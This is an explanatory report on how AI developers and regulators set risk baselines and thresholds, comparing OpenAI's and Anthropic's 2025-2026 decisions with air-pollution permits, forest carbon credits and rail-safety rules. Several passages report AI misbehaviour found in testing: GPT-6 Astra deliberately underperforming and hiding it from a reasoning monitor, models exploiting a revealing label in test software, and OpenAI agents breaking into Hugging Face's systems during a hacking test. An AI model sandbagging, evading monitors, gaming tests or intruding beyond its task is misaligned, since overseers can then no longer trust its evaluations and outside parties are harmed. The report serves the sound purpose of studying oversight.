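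Other risks grow with the number of users or models. Suppose a model without a certain safeguard gives seriously harmful health advice to one user in a million each year. If a small company with 20 million users drops the safeguard, it causes 20 cases a year. If a company with 500 million users then does the same, it causes 500 more, so the supposedly marginal increase is 25 times the number of cases the first company caused.

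For loss of control, Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing a disaster. A second such model roughly doubles the chance, and ten models would raise it to 9.6% if their risks were independent. The total would be lower if all ten had the same flaw, so that either all failed or none did, and higher if escaped models helped one another.

The case for considering competitors' models is strongest when the risk is theft of model weights. A thief gains little by stealing a model if an equally capable one is free to download. This comparison remains valid because nobody can withdraw published weights, whereas a comparison with a competitor's chatbot could become outdated if the competitor fixes its safeguards. Williams and colleagues read Commitment 6 of the EU's Code of Practice as allowing companies to compare themselves with open models when they decide on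 security. They find it less clear whether companies may do the same for safety measures, such as refusing dangerous requests.

### How small increases add up

Marginal risk became popular in AI policy during a debate about open-weight models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which Koessler and colleagues cite for the idea, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues objected that critics of open models often described dangers without asking how much the models added to them. They were in effect asking for a control group, which was fair, because a study showing that a chatbot can find the instructions for a weapon proves very little if a search engine already finds them. Their review concluded that existing research wasn't enough to determine the added risk relative to existing technologies.

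There is also a practical argument for comparison. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, consider organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system. The right answers are often unknown, or known only years later, so nobody can calculate the absolute risk of either the process or the system. An organisation may still be able to tell whether the AI system is worse than the existing process.

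*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of the risk creep that can follow when the baseline for a new AI model is last year's model. The increases compound. If risk stands at 100 in 2023 and each of five releases adds 15% to the previous level, risk reaches 100 × 1.15⁵ ≈ 201 after the fifth release.

| Release | Total risk | Points added by this release | Rise over the last release | Rise over 2023 |
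|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115.0 | 15.0 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 132.3 | 17.3 | 15% | 32% |
| 3 | 152.1 | 19.8 | 15% | 52% |
| 4 | 174.9 | 22.8 | 15% | 75% |
| 5 | 201.1 | 26.2 | 15% | 101% |

Suppose each release adds 15% to the risk of the last one, starting from a 2023 level of 100. A rule that applies only when a release adds more than 20% to the last one never takes effect, although the risk doubles after five releases. If the 20% is measured from the fixed 2023 baseline, the second release exceeds it. If the threshold is 20 points over the last release, the fourth release exceeds it, because 15% of a larger total is a larger amount. Stating increases in absolute terms, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, therefore helps a little even if the baseline moves.

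A company could also avoid the rule by releasing smaller updates more often. If each release raises the risk by 5%, the risk doubles after 15 releases, but even the last of them adds less than 10 points, so none crosses a threshold of 20 points over the previous release. A regulator could prevent this by limiting the increase per year instead of per release.

A yearly limit on each company would still miss risk that builds up across companies. If five companies each release one model a year, and each model adds 15% to the risk from the best one already on the market, the risk doubles in a year. Every company can correctly report that it added 15%, and none has broken a rule. Somebody has to track the total, and no single developer is well placed to do it.

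The calculation assumes that defences don't improve. If hospitals and software companies cut the risk by 13% between releases, that would cancel each 15% rise, and the total would stay at about 100. This matters for the choice of baseline, because a test that gives people new models but keeps the hospital defences of 2023 would show a doubling that hadn't happened. The example also treats risk as a known number, but a rise of 15% is well within the error of any current estimate. A developer could therefore miss all five increases if it measured each release separately, but comparing the fifth model with 2023 would give it a much larger difference to detect.

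*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* recommends that developers state which baseline they use, publish more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Stating the baseline takes very little effort, and a regulator could require it immediately. Reducing the total risk is much harder, because a company can strengthen the safeguards on its own chatbot but can't recall a competitor's model, and nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

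### Whether a fixed baseline punishes careful companies

The Frontier Model Forum worries that if a developer holds itself to a fixed baseline, such as the risk level of 2023, while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, it will lose customers and the danger will remain. The Forum doubts that developers could keep to such a baseline without industry-wide or international standards. It also points out that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, so a standard from 2023 could eventually become outdated.

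But the Forum also acknowledges the danger of risk creep, and adds that an irresponsible company could move the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model. A few months later, Williams and colleagues likewise warn that the least responsible developer could set the standard for the industry. They agree with the Forum that comparing a model with some baseline is generally sensible. They disagree mainly about what a company should do after a competitor has behaved badly.

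The fear of being undercut by less careful competitors is a good reason for caution about fixed baselines in company policies, but a weaker reason against them in law. A company's own policy doesn't bind its competitors, while a law applies to every developer that wants to sell in its market. If California required strong safeguards for any model that raised novices' success by 10 points over a pre-AI baseline, a careless company would have to add them too, and a careful one would lose much less by having them. The fear is still partly justified when the careless developer is abroad or has already published its weights.

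A law could also separate the two ways company frameworks now use baselines, though no existing law does. It could use a fixed baseline to decide whether a model needs safeguards, and allow comparisons with other models only when deciding how much a particular safeguard would help. To stop these comparisons from undoing the requirement for safeguards, it could set a ceiling on the total, above which no one could use a competitor's behaviour as an excuse. In the five-release example, a ceiling of 50% above the 2023 level would end that excuse at the third release.

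The Forum suggests a milder compromise, in which developers commit to safety standards at least as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough information, publicly or privately, for others to rely on. This would work reasonably well if "current" referred to the date of the commitment, but if the baseline moved with industry practice, standards could fall without any company breaking its commitment.

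## Threshold decisions made on real models in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have to apply their thresholds each time they release a leading model. They explain the results in safety reports called system cards, published with the model. Sometimes a company couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold and had to decide how to handle the uncertainty.

### Rating a model High as a precaution

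In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that browses the web and carries out tasks, and treated it as High in biology. OpenAI's framework defines that level as being able to meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat, and OpenAI had no definite proof that the model could do this. In February 2026, OpenAI also treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in hacking because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

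This approach puts the burden of proof on the developer, so an inconclusive result, like the one Hong and colleagues got in their study of 153 novices, counts as a reason to add safeguards.

OpenAI was still using a precautionary High rating in biology when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, with thresholds based on how well human experts did.

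| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Fixing published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Fixing unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model knew the answer. OpenAI therefore counts refusals as successes to get a cautious upper estimate. Astra exceeds two thresholds on the raw scores and three on the adjusted ones. It exceeds the third, for tacit knowledge, only when its 16 refusals on 60 questions count as successes. OpenAI is considering retiring that test and the one on unpublished protocols because models may have saturated them. If it did, Astra would exceed one of the two remaining thresholds.

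These tests compare the model with experts, whereas the High level depends on how much more the model helps novices than the tools of 2021 did. A model could know more than most virologists and still fail to help a beginner complete eight weeks of laboratory work. OpenAI acknowledges that further laboratory uplift studies may change its conclusion.

The Critical level in biology covers models that can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the full engineering cycle without human help. Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests for this level. One test involves predicting how well bat coronaviruses enter cells through the proteins of different mammals. Astra's best score on it was 0.45, and the threshold was 0.75. OpenAI set that threshold after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and calls it preliminary.

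Three of those four tests were new, and OpenAI retired two older ones in the same system card. Astra was also far below the thresholds on the retired tests, scoring 0% against a threshold of 30% on one and 11% against 90% on the other, so OpenAI did not need to change the tests to keep it below the thresholds. OpenAI had good reason to drop the test with the 30% threshold, since a label in the test software revealed that only one of five options was correct, and some versions of the model detected it.

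### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level in hacking

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human intervention. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The threshold depends only on the model's capabilities, with no comparison to other models or to what hackers could do before.

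On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached it. No earlier OpenAI model had received that rating.

Benchmarks contributed less to the decision than one might expect. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI suspected that Astra had memorized some of the answers. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw and broke in using a different published flaw from memory. OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws published after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and exploited two previously unreported flaws.

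The most direct evidence came from laboratory attacks on real software. OpenAI gave Astra a browser's source code, standard tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (helper agents that work in parallel). OpenAI's experts supervised but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. In a separate test, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

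Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

It isn't clear that this amounts to "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI describes successes against one browser and one operating system, and Irregular may have meant something stricter by "fully hardened" than OpenAI does by "hardened". OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, even though it brought delays and extra work. A less cautious company could have rated the model High on the same results, and that rating would have been hard to disprove.

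A capability-gain threshold would have avoided the argument about "many" and "hardened". Astra solved 38% of Irregular's challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 15%, so a trigger of 10 percentage points over the previous model would clearly have applied. But it would also have applied if every extra success had been against a poorly defended target, which would presumably matter to a regulator.

### What the Critical rating changed

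Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a High rating requires adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical rating also requires them during development. Safeguards during development make sense for a model that could attack other computers while its developer is still testing it. From 7 August, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It also began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including in training and tests.

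OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after giving it the Critical rating, and initially limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. On a set of prompts designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, a criminal who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. To stop people who keep trying, OpenAI relies on further safeguards, such as software that looks for misuse across several conversations.

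It is hard to say how much of OpenAI's response came from the threshold, because *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the early evidence about Astra and a July break-in as reasons for strengthening safeguards. In the break-in, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks afterward and held back some larger training runs for longer. Astra wasn't involved in the break-in, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical, so waiting for its highest threshold before securing its own tests would have been too late.

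### Anthropic's two biological thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for making known weapons and CB-2 for making new ones. It treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, according to the model's *System Card* (2026), published on 22 September. Anthropic released the model with the same expanded biological safeguards as the earlier Claude Fable 5 and 5.1.

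Anthropic based its CB-2 decision for Opus 5.5 largely on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and found only modest differences between them. It had already decided that several weaknesses disqualified Mythos 5.1 from CB-2, and Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of them. Anthropic believes these weaknesses limit how well the model can replace scarce human experts.

This resembles the safe reference model in the EU's Code of Practice, and it could likewise miss the added risk from a cheaper model that scores the same. Anthropic had used similar reasoning for Claude Opus 5 in July. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, thought the reasoning made sense, provided Anthropic had confirmed that a model at half the price and somewhat faster didn't change the answer. Opus 5.5 costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical workloads, according to Anthropic's *Introducing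 Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

Anthropic partly guards against risk creep by identifying particular weaknesses in Mythos 5.1. If a later model overcame them, Anthropic could no longer cite the later model's overall similarity to Mythos 5.1 as a reason to keep it below CB-2.

### Has AI doubled the speed of AI research?

Anthropic also tests whether AI has greatly accelerated its own research. This is a capability-gain threshold in use, because it measures an increase over a baseline. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic reports that its internal measures do not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development that it can attribute to AI, and that the model is far from able to replace its research scientists and engineers. Anthropic reached similar conclusions about Opus 5 in July.

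The version of Anthropic's policy in force in 2025 compared a doubling in the pace of progress with the average pace from early 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic measured progress in effective training compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms, and estimated that it had grown about 35-fold a year over that period. Two years of such progress in one year would mean growth of 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000-fold.

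Whether the pace of progress has doubled depends heavily on the choice of baseline years. Suppose a company's best model improved by 10 points a year on some index between 2018 and 2024, by 16 points in 2025 and by 22 in 2026. The 2026 pace is more than double the 2018 to 2024 pace, but only 38% above the 2025 pace. If the company updated its baseline every year, it might never record a doubling.

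Attributing the increase to AI requires a second comparison. The company in this example probably also hired people and bought chips. If the new staff and chips alone would have raised its pace to 14 points in 2026, AI has multiplied the pace by 22/14, or about 1.6, and the company hasn't met the threshold. The figure of 14 is an inaction baseline like the one in the gridworlds, but it has to be estimated because nobody can simulate the company's year without AI.

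A randomised trial could help, but METR had trouble recruiting programmers who would work without AI, and an AI company would probably have even more trouble. A company could also survey its staff, but such evidence can be weak, as Anthropic's attempt shows. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's main evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers was a survey of 16 employees. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were no longer useful because the models did too well on them.

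METR found the survey too small and its questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. Even if the other 15 people had all answered no, up to 18% of the staff could still disagree with them, by a standard calculation. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from this model automating research was very low, but it relied on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original report alone.

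METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially before it fully automated anyone's job. Testing research speed addresses that objection better than testing whether a model can replace an employee, but it still requires good measurements. In July, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic was judging its models' autonomy on "vibes".

### Leading a quarter of the work

Anthropic's statement that its research speed has not doubled may seem inconsistent with some of its other figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude directed the work under human supervision.

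The claims can all be true, because AI's share of the work and the speed of the work are different measures. Suppose a project used to take 100 days, and Claude now leads the tasks that filled 26 of them. Even if Claude finished those tasks instantly, the project would take 74 days, only 1.35 times as fast. To halve the time, AI would also have to help people do the remaining work about one and a half times as fast. The 80% figure for code has the same limitation, because researchers also have to choose experiments and wait for computers to run them.

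The share can even grow without saving anyone time. If the staff do 100 pieces of work as before, and Claude leads another 35 minor experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, Claude leads 26% of the total, but progress might hardly change. Claude could also lead very little and still speed up research enormously by giving people good ideas.

Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to rate who led the work. A model might overrate its own contribution or count routine work as leadership, so the 26% is itself uncertain. The rise from under 1% would be more informative if Anthropic used the same method in both months and people checked a sample of the ratings.

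Despite these doubts, the rise is a warning that the research speed test could soon have a different result. If the tasks Claude led had taken up half the project's time and Claude had done them instantly, that alone would have doubled the project's speed. The test is also slow because the doubling must be "sustained". A company needs months of data to show that a doubling has lasted, and by then it has already had months of faster research. METR recommended that Anthropic report evidence that could act as a leading indicator. A regulator could combine such indicators with a lower threshold, such as a 50% increase, for extra monitoring.

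### Changing what a threshold does

OpenAI and Anthropic can also change the consequences of crossing a threshold, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy tied capability thresholds to required safeguards, grouped into AI Safety Levels. If Anthropic could not provide the safeguards a model required, it was supposed to pause. In May 2025, Anthropic applied the third level to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before determining whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold.

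Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer requires the company to pause when it lacks a significant lead. It relies instead on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safeguards, and Risk Reports, in which the company assesses its overall risk. In the February 2026 report's chapter on automated research, Anthropic describes how the harm might happen, which models are relevant, how they are used and what protections it has, and gives an overall assessment.

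This has advantages when a threshold is a poor proxy for risk, such as when a model crosses it but poses little danger because nobody outside the company can use it. But an outsider can much more easily check a rule that links a test result to a particular safeguard than a judgement that risk is "very low". The consequence of a doubling in research speed could also now depend partly on how far ahead Anthropic is, so the same measurement might lead to a pause in one year and not in the next.

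SaferAI, a French non-profit that studies AI risk management, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria in late 2025. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost no company had quantified the risk it would accept or specified the capabilities at which it would stop development. The scores depend on SaferAI's choice of criteria, many of which did not concern thresholds. But the missing stopping points are a serious gap in any framework meant to bind the company that wrote it. OpenAI's Critical level is more specific than most, but it still left OpenAI to judge whether Astra met it and whether the safeguards were good enough.

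### How far outsiders have confirmed the decisions

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff advises the company's leadership on whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the leadership decides. Outside testers contribute evidence but have no vote.

External evaluators also work under conditions that limit what they can confirm. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks to examine whether AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it. METR states that it was not trying to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies, so Anthropic's statement that external testing was consistent with its decision does not mean that METR verified compliance. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish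 its findings.

There are also very few decisions to learn from. OpenAI has rated one model Critical in one area, and Anthropic has not announced that any model has doubled the company's research speed. Nobody knows whether either company would follow its framework as carefully as it has so far if that meant cancelling a major release.

Findings that a model has not reached a threshold deserve the most scrutiny, because a model that does badly in a test may be able to do better. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to hide this, software that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. It has not reported that Astra underperformed without being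 told to in the tests that decided its ratings, but a drop of the same size on the tacit-knowledge test would have lowered Astra's adjusted score from 90% to 74%, below the threshold of 80%.

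## How other fields of regulation chose their baselines

Rules that depend on a change from a baseline were in use long before AI regulation. American air-pollution permits, carbon credits for protected forests and a European rail-safety principle all use baselines, and the first two have caused long disputes. In both, companies benefit from a high baseline, as an AI developer does when it compares a new model with very capable existing tools.

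### Permits for modified factories

Since 1977, the Clean Air Act's New Source Review programme has required companies to get a permit before building a major new source of pollution and to install modern pollution controls. Congress exempted existing plants until their owners make a physical or operational change that increases emissions. Gremillion (2007), in *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy Corporation*, describes a tradition of preferential treatment for older plants. The EU's Code of Practice similarly makes it easier to use an AI model as a safe reference if the model was on the market before the Code came out.

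An increase in emissions counts only if it is significant. eCFR's *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality*, the regulation's online text as of July 2026, sets thresholds for individual pollutants, such as 40 tons a year for sulphur dioxide, 100 for carbon monoxide and 0.6 for lead. Any increase in a regulated pollutant without a threshold is significant.

Before construction starts, the owner of an existing plant estimates its highest yearly emissions over the five years after the project, or ten years for some projects that add capacity. The owner then subtracts the baseline, an average of past emissions. If the increase is below the threshold, the project needs no permit under this programme. If it is above, the owner also counts other recent increases and cuts at the plant. Suppose a project adds 100 tons of sulphur dioxide a year, but closing a furnace three years ago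 cut 70 tons. The net increase is 30 tons, which is below the threshold, so the owner still doesn't need a permit.

The first step covers one project at a time, so increases can accumulate across projects, much like risk creep. Five projects that each add 35 tons could add 175 tons without a permit, unless officials treat them as a single project. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) proposed revising the definition of "project" and making any cuts that an owner counts in the first step enforceable. As of July 2026, the provision on that step still didn't require those cuts to be enforceable.

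### Who picks the two years

From 1980, the baseline was usually a plant's average emissions over the two years before the project. An owner could use another period if officials agreed it was more representative. EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NSR)* (2002) let owners choose any 24 consecutive months from the previous ten years, or from the previous five for power stations. Owners can choose a different period for each pollutant.

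Suppose a cement plant emitted 510 tons of sulphur dioxide a year in its two busiest years and 375 tons a year in the last two, and its owner expects it to emit 530 tons a year after a renovation. That is 155 tons more than in the last two years, which exceeds the 40-ton threshold for needing a permit, but only 20 tons more than in the busiest years. The owner therefore chooses the busiest years as the baseline and avoids the permit.

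Owners can only choose a baseline period that has adequate records. They must leave out of the baseline any emissions that broke the law at the time, and owners of plants other than power stations must generally also leave out emissions that would break today's limits.

Several states and environmental groups challenged the ten-year window in *State of New York v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2005. The states argued that "increases" normally means a rise from the level just before the change. They said the value a new engine adds to an old car is measured from what the car was worth just before the engine was replaced, not when the old engine was in perfect condition. EPA replied that the moment just before a change can be a poor comparison, just as comparing a night with the preceding afternoon is a poor way to measure the effect of warm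 weather that arrived in the evening.

EPA chose the longer window because, under the older approach, a recession that cut a plant's production also lowered its baseline, leaving the plant less room to recover without needing a permit. New Jersey had complained about this years before it joined other states in defending that approach in court. A study of nine industries commissioned by EPA found business cycles of three to eight years and recommended using at least ten years of data.

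The environmental groups objected that an industry with a short cycle could choose among two or three peaks. This is a problem because choosing the highest period raises the baseline even when nothing has changed. If a plant's yearly emissions vary randomly by about 10% around a stable average, its highest two-year period in ten years will typically be about 9% above that average. An AI developer that could choose among several old control groups would have the same advantage. If novices without AI succeeded 4%, 7% and 11% of the time in three trials, the developer would choose 11%.

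The two sides also disagreed about how much the window mattered. The challengers cited an estimate that it would let 1,273 plants in twelve states emit nearly 1.4 million more tons. EPA criticized this estimate for assuming that plants would pollute up to their old levels and for ignoring cuts elsewhere at the same plants. EPA estimated that 90% of the programme's benefits came from sources the window didn't affect, and that legal limits already constrained 70% of the remaining sources, which left roughly 3%. Both sides' figures are predictions, not measurements of what plants did after the rule changed.

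The challengers didn't answer EPA's criticisms, and the court upheld the window. It deferred to the agency under a standard that the Supreme Court has since abandoned, and accepted that a single window for every industry was less accurate than case-by-case decisions but easier to administer. An AI regulator could make its rule similarly simple by choosing the baseline period itself, before any developer knows which period would help its next model.

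### Emissions per hour or per year

Even with a fixed period, the result depends on what the regulator measures. Duke Energy ran 30 coal-fired generating units and, between 1988 and 2000, replaced or redesigned 29 sets of boiler tubes so the units would last longer and could run more hours each day. The government sued because Duke had done this without permits. Duke replied that none of the units emitted more per hour than before.

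In *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy Corporation* in 2007, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the 1980 permit regulations under the Clean Air Act measured yearly emissions, although another programme under the same Act used an hourly rate. If a unit that emits 2 tons an hour runs for 6,000 hours a year instead of 5,000, its yearly emissions rise by 2,000 tons while its hourly rate stays the same. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts, where Duke could still try to argue that EPA was retroactively punishing twenty years of accepted practice.

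AI tests usually measure something closer to the hourly rate, so they can miss the added harm from a cheaper model that criminals use more often, though it is no better per attempt. To detect that harm, a regulator would also have to measure use, which it can't do before release.

Congress may change the measure. The *New Source Review Permitting Improvement Act* (2026), a bill that a U.S. House committee sent to the full House in April, would count an increase only if the highest hourly emissions rate a plant could achieve was above the highest it could have achieved at any time in the previous ten years. The yearly test would still apply to major plants, so their projects would need a permit only if they met both tests. Projects like Duke's would probably not need one, since the government didn't claim that Duke's projects had raised the maximum hourly rate.

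The bill measures what a plant *could* emit, which is a little like measuring attainable utility. Whether such a measure is strict depends on what the regulator compares it with. The court in *State of New York v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* described an earlier case in which a company wanted to replace cement kilns that ran 60% of the time with a cleaner kiln. In an example with invented emissions, the old kilns emit 100 kilograms an hour when running, the new one emits 80, and the company expects to run the new one 65% of the time. Averaged over every hour of the year, emissions would be expected to fall from 60 to 52 kilograms an hour.

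| Comparison | Old kilns | New kiln | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual use before, full capacity after | 60 | 80 | +20 |
| Actual use before, expected use after | 60 | 52 | −8 |
| Full capacity before and after | 100 | 80 | −20 |

EPA used the first comparison in that case and won. Another appeals court later found it unfair to assume that a renovated power station would run at full capacity, and EPA now generally uses the second comparison for existing equipment. It still uses the first for new equipment, which has no history to base a forecast on.

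An AI evaluator can easily, by accident, compare what ordinary users managed with an old model to the best that experts could get from a new one. Part of the measured gain then comes from the experts. The regulator should compare both models in ordinary use or both at their best performance.

### Checking the prediction

Under New Source Review, officials can compare an owner's prediction with the emissions that follow, which is a great advantage over most AI rules. If a project causes a significant increase in emissions, it counts as a major modification whatever the owner predicted.

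This check needs records, but the 2002 rule let owners skip them if they saw no reasonable possibility that a project would count as a modification. The court found this exemption arbitrary because EPA had not explained how it could enforce the programme without the records, and sent it back to the agency to justify or replace. An AI developer that keeps little evidence because it has decided a model is far from a threshold creates the same difficulty for anyone who later wants to check that decision.

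Officials still can't check everything against records. Owners may exclude emissions that the plant could already have produced during the baseline period and that are unrelated to the project, such as those from growing demand. Suppose emissions rise by 90 tons and the owner attributes 60 to demand. The remaining 30 tons are below the threshold. Officials can measure the 90 tons, but to check the 60 they have to estimate how much the plant would have produced without the renovation. Anthropic has to make a similar estimate when it decides how much of an increase in its research speed came from AI.

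The baseline can also shift when an agency changes a definition elsewhere in the rule. In May, EPA (2026) proposed letting companies build parts that emit nothing, such as some cement pads and wiring, before they get a permit. According to the law firm Sidley's *EPA Proposal Could Reduce New Source Review-Related Delays for Major Construction Projects* (2026), the main requirements for polluting equipment would stay the same. But for power stations, the five-year window ends when the owner begins "actual construction", which EPA wants to redefine. If building a pad no longer counted, the window could start and end some months later. That may make little difference in most cases, but it shows why AI rules need to clearly define the date they count from.

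The comparison with AI has limits. A factory's baseline can come from years of its own emissions, measured in tons. A new AI model has no past use, and regulators have to measure people's abilities through trials or proxies. If a prediction about a factory turns out to be wrong, officials can also order it to install a filter, but nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

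### Carbon credits for forests

With forest carbon credits, the baseline is a forecast of something that never happens. A developer pays to protect a forest, predicts how much of it would have disappeared otherwise, and sells a credit for each ton of carbon dioxide the project is supposed to have kept out of the air:

Credits = (predicted loss − actual loss) × carbon dioxide per hectare

Suppose the developer predicts that 10,000 hectares of forest would be lost without the project, and 2,000 are lost with it. If each hectare holds the equivalent of 400 tons of carbon dioxide, the project earns 3.2 million credits. If only 2,500 hectares would really have been lost without the project, it should have earned 200,000. Satellites can't confirm the developer's prediction because they only show the forest that was actually lost.

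For years, developers prepared these forecasts themselves, under methods approved by registries such as Verra, the largest. They often based the forecasts on past deforestation in a nearby region, which gave them a reason to choose a region where people were clearing forest quickly.

Thales West and colleagues tested such forecasts in *Science* in 2023. They studied 26 projects in six countries and compared each with a weighted mix of unprotected areas where deforestation had previously followed a similar path. Most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation. Among projects with enough published information, West and colleagues estimated that 5.4 million of an expected 89 million credits, or about 6%, represented real reductions.

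A forecast can be wrong without being dishonest. In an earlier study of twelve projects in the Brazilian Amazon, West and colleagues found that part of the gap arose because deforestation had fallen across the region while the projects were starting. The forecasts assumed that the older, higher rates would continue, so the projects received credit for a decline that had other causes. An AI developer that keeps an old estimate of what criminals can do without AI could make a similar mistake if hospitals' defences have improved since.

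Verra objected that the control areas didn't reflect the local causes of deforestation at each project. In a published rebuttal, Edward Mitchard and colleagues argued that the *Science* study used unsuitable forest data, matched projects with poor controls and contained calculation errors. They thought these flaws biased the study against finding that projects worked.

A more favourable study, by Alejandro Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues, compared 40 projects in nine countries with similar unprotected forest and found deforestation 47% lower in the projects during their first five years. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding about credits. A developer might predict that a forest will lose 10% of its trees, when similar forests lose 1% and the project loses 0.53%. The project has then cut deforestation by 47%, but only about 5% of its credits are justified.

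In 2023 Verra introduced a method that takes away much of developers' freedom to choose a convenient baseline. It uses deforestation data for a whole region and divides the expected loss among projects according to a risk map. The regional forecast can still be wrong.

AI regulators would find it harder to check a forecast this way. Researchers can look for an unprotected forest that resembles a protected one. But a major AI model becomes available in many countries almost at once, so there may be no similar society without it. A randomized trial provides a control group for one task, but it can't show how many attacks would have happened in a country where nobody had the model.

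### At least as safe as the old system

European transport regulation includes a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "overall at least as good". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes it as a requirement that a new system introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. If a railway replaces its signals, the baseline is equipment already in use that has an accident record, so the comparison does not require forecasting a hypothetical world.

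GAMAB is the rail equivalent of a post-AI baseline, except that it permits no increase in risk. If the estimates are accurate, risk can't gradually rise from one system to the next. If a new system turns out to be safer and becomes the state of the art, the standard becomes stricter.

The word "overall" leaves some room for trade-offs. A new rail system with slightly more accidents on platforms might still comply if it had fewer collisions. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could offset extra help with network intrusion by making its model better at refusing to assist with fraud, unless the regulator tested each danger separately.

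GAMAB works best when the new system does the same job as an old one that people already consider safe enough. Neither condition holds reliably for AI. Developers build new models largely to do things existing ones can't, and some of the new abilities are dangerous. A regulator could still require the new model's safeguards to offset the extra danger, but it would first need good evidence that the old model was safe enough.

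### Limits without a baseline

Aviation and nuclear regulators also use absolute limits, which don't depend on an older system. The American aviation limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

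GAMAB and an absolute limit can disagree in either direction. If an old nuclear plant has a risk of 1 in 4,000 and its replacement has a risk of 1 in 5,000, the replacement passes GAMAB but exceeds the absolute limit. If the old plant's risk is 1 in 3 million and the replacement's is 1 in 2 million, the replacement fails GAMAB although its risk is broadly acceptable. An absolute limit also doesn't depend on how dangerous a competitor's product is, so the clauses in AI company frameworks that allow weaker safeguards after a competitor's release would be incompatible with it.

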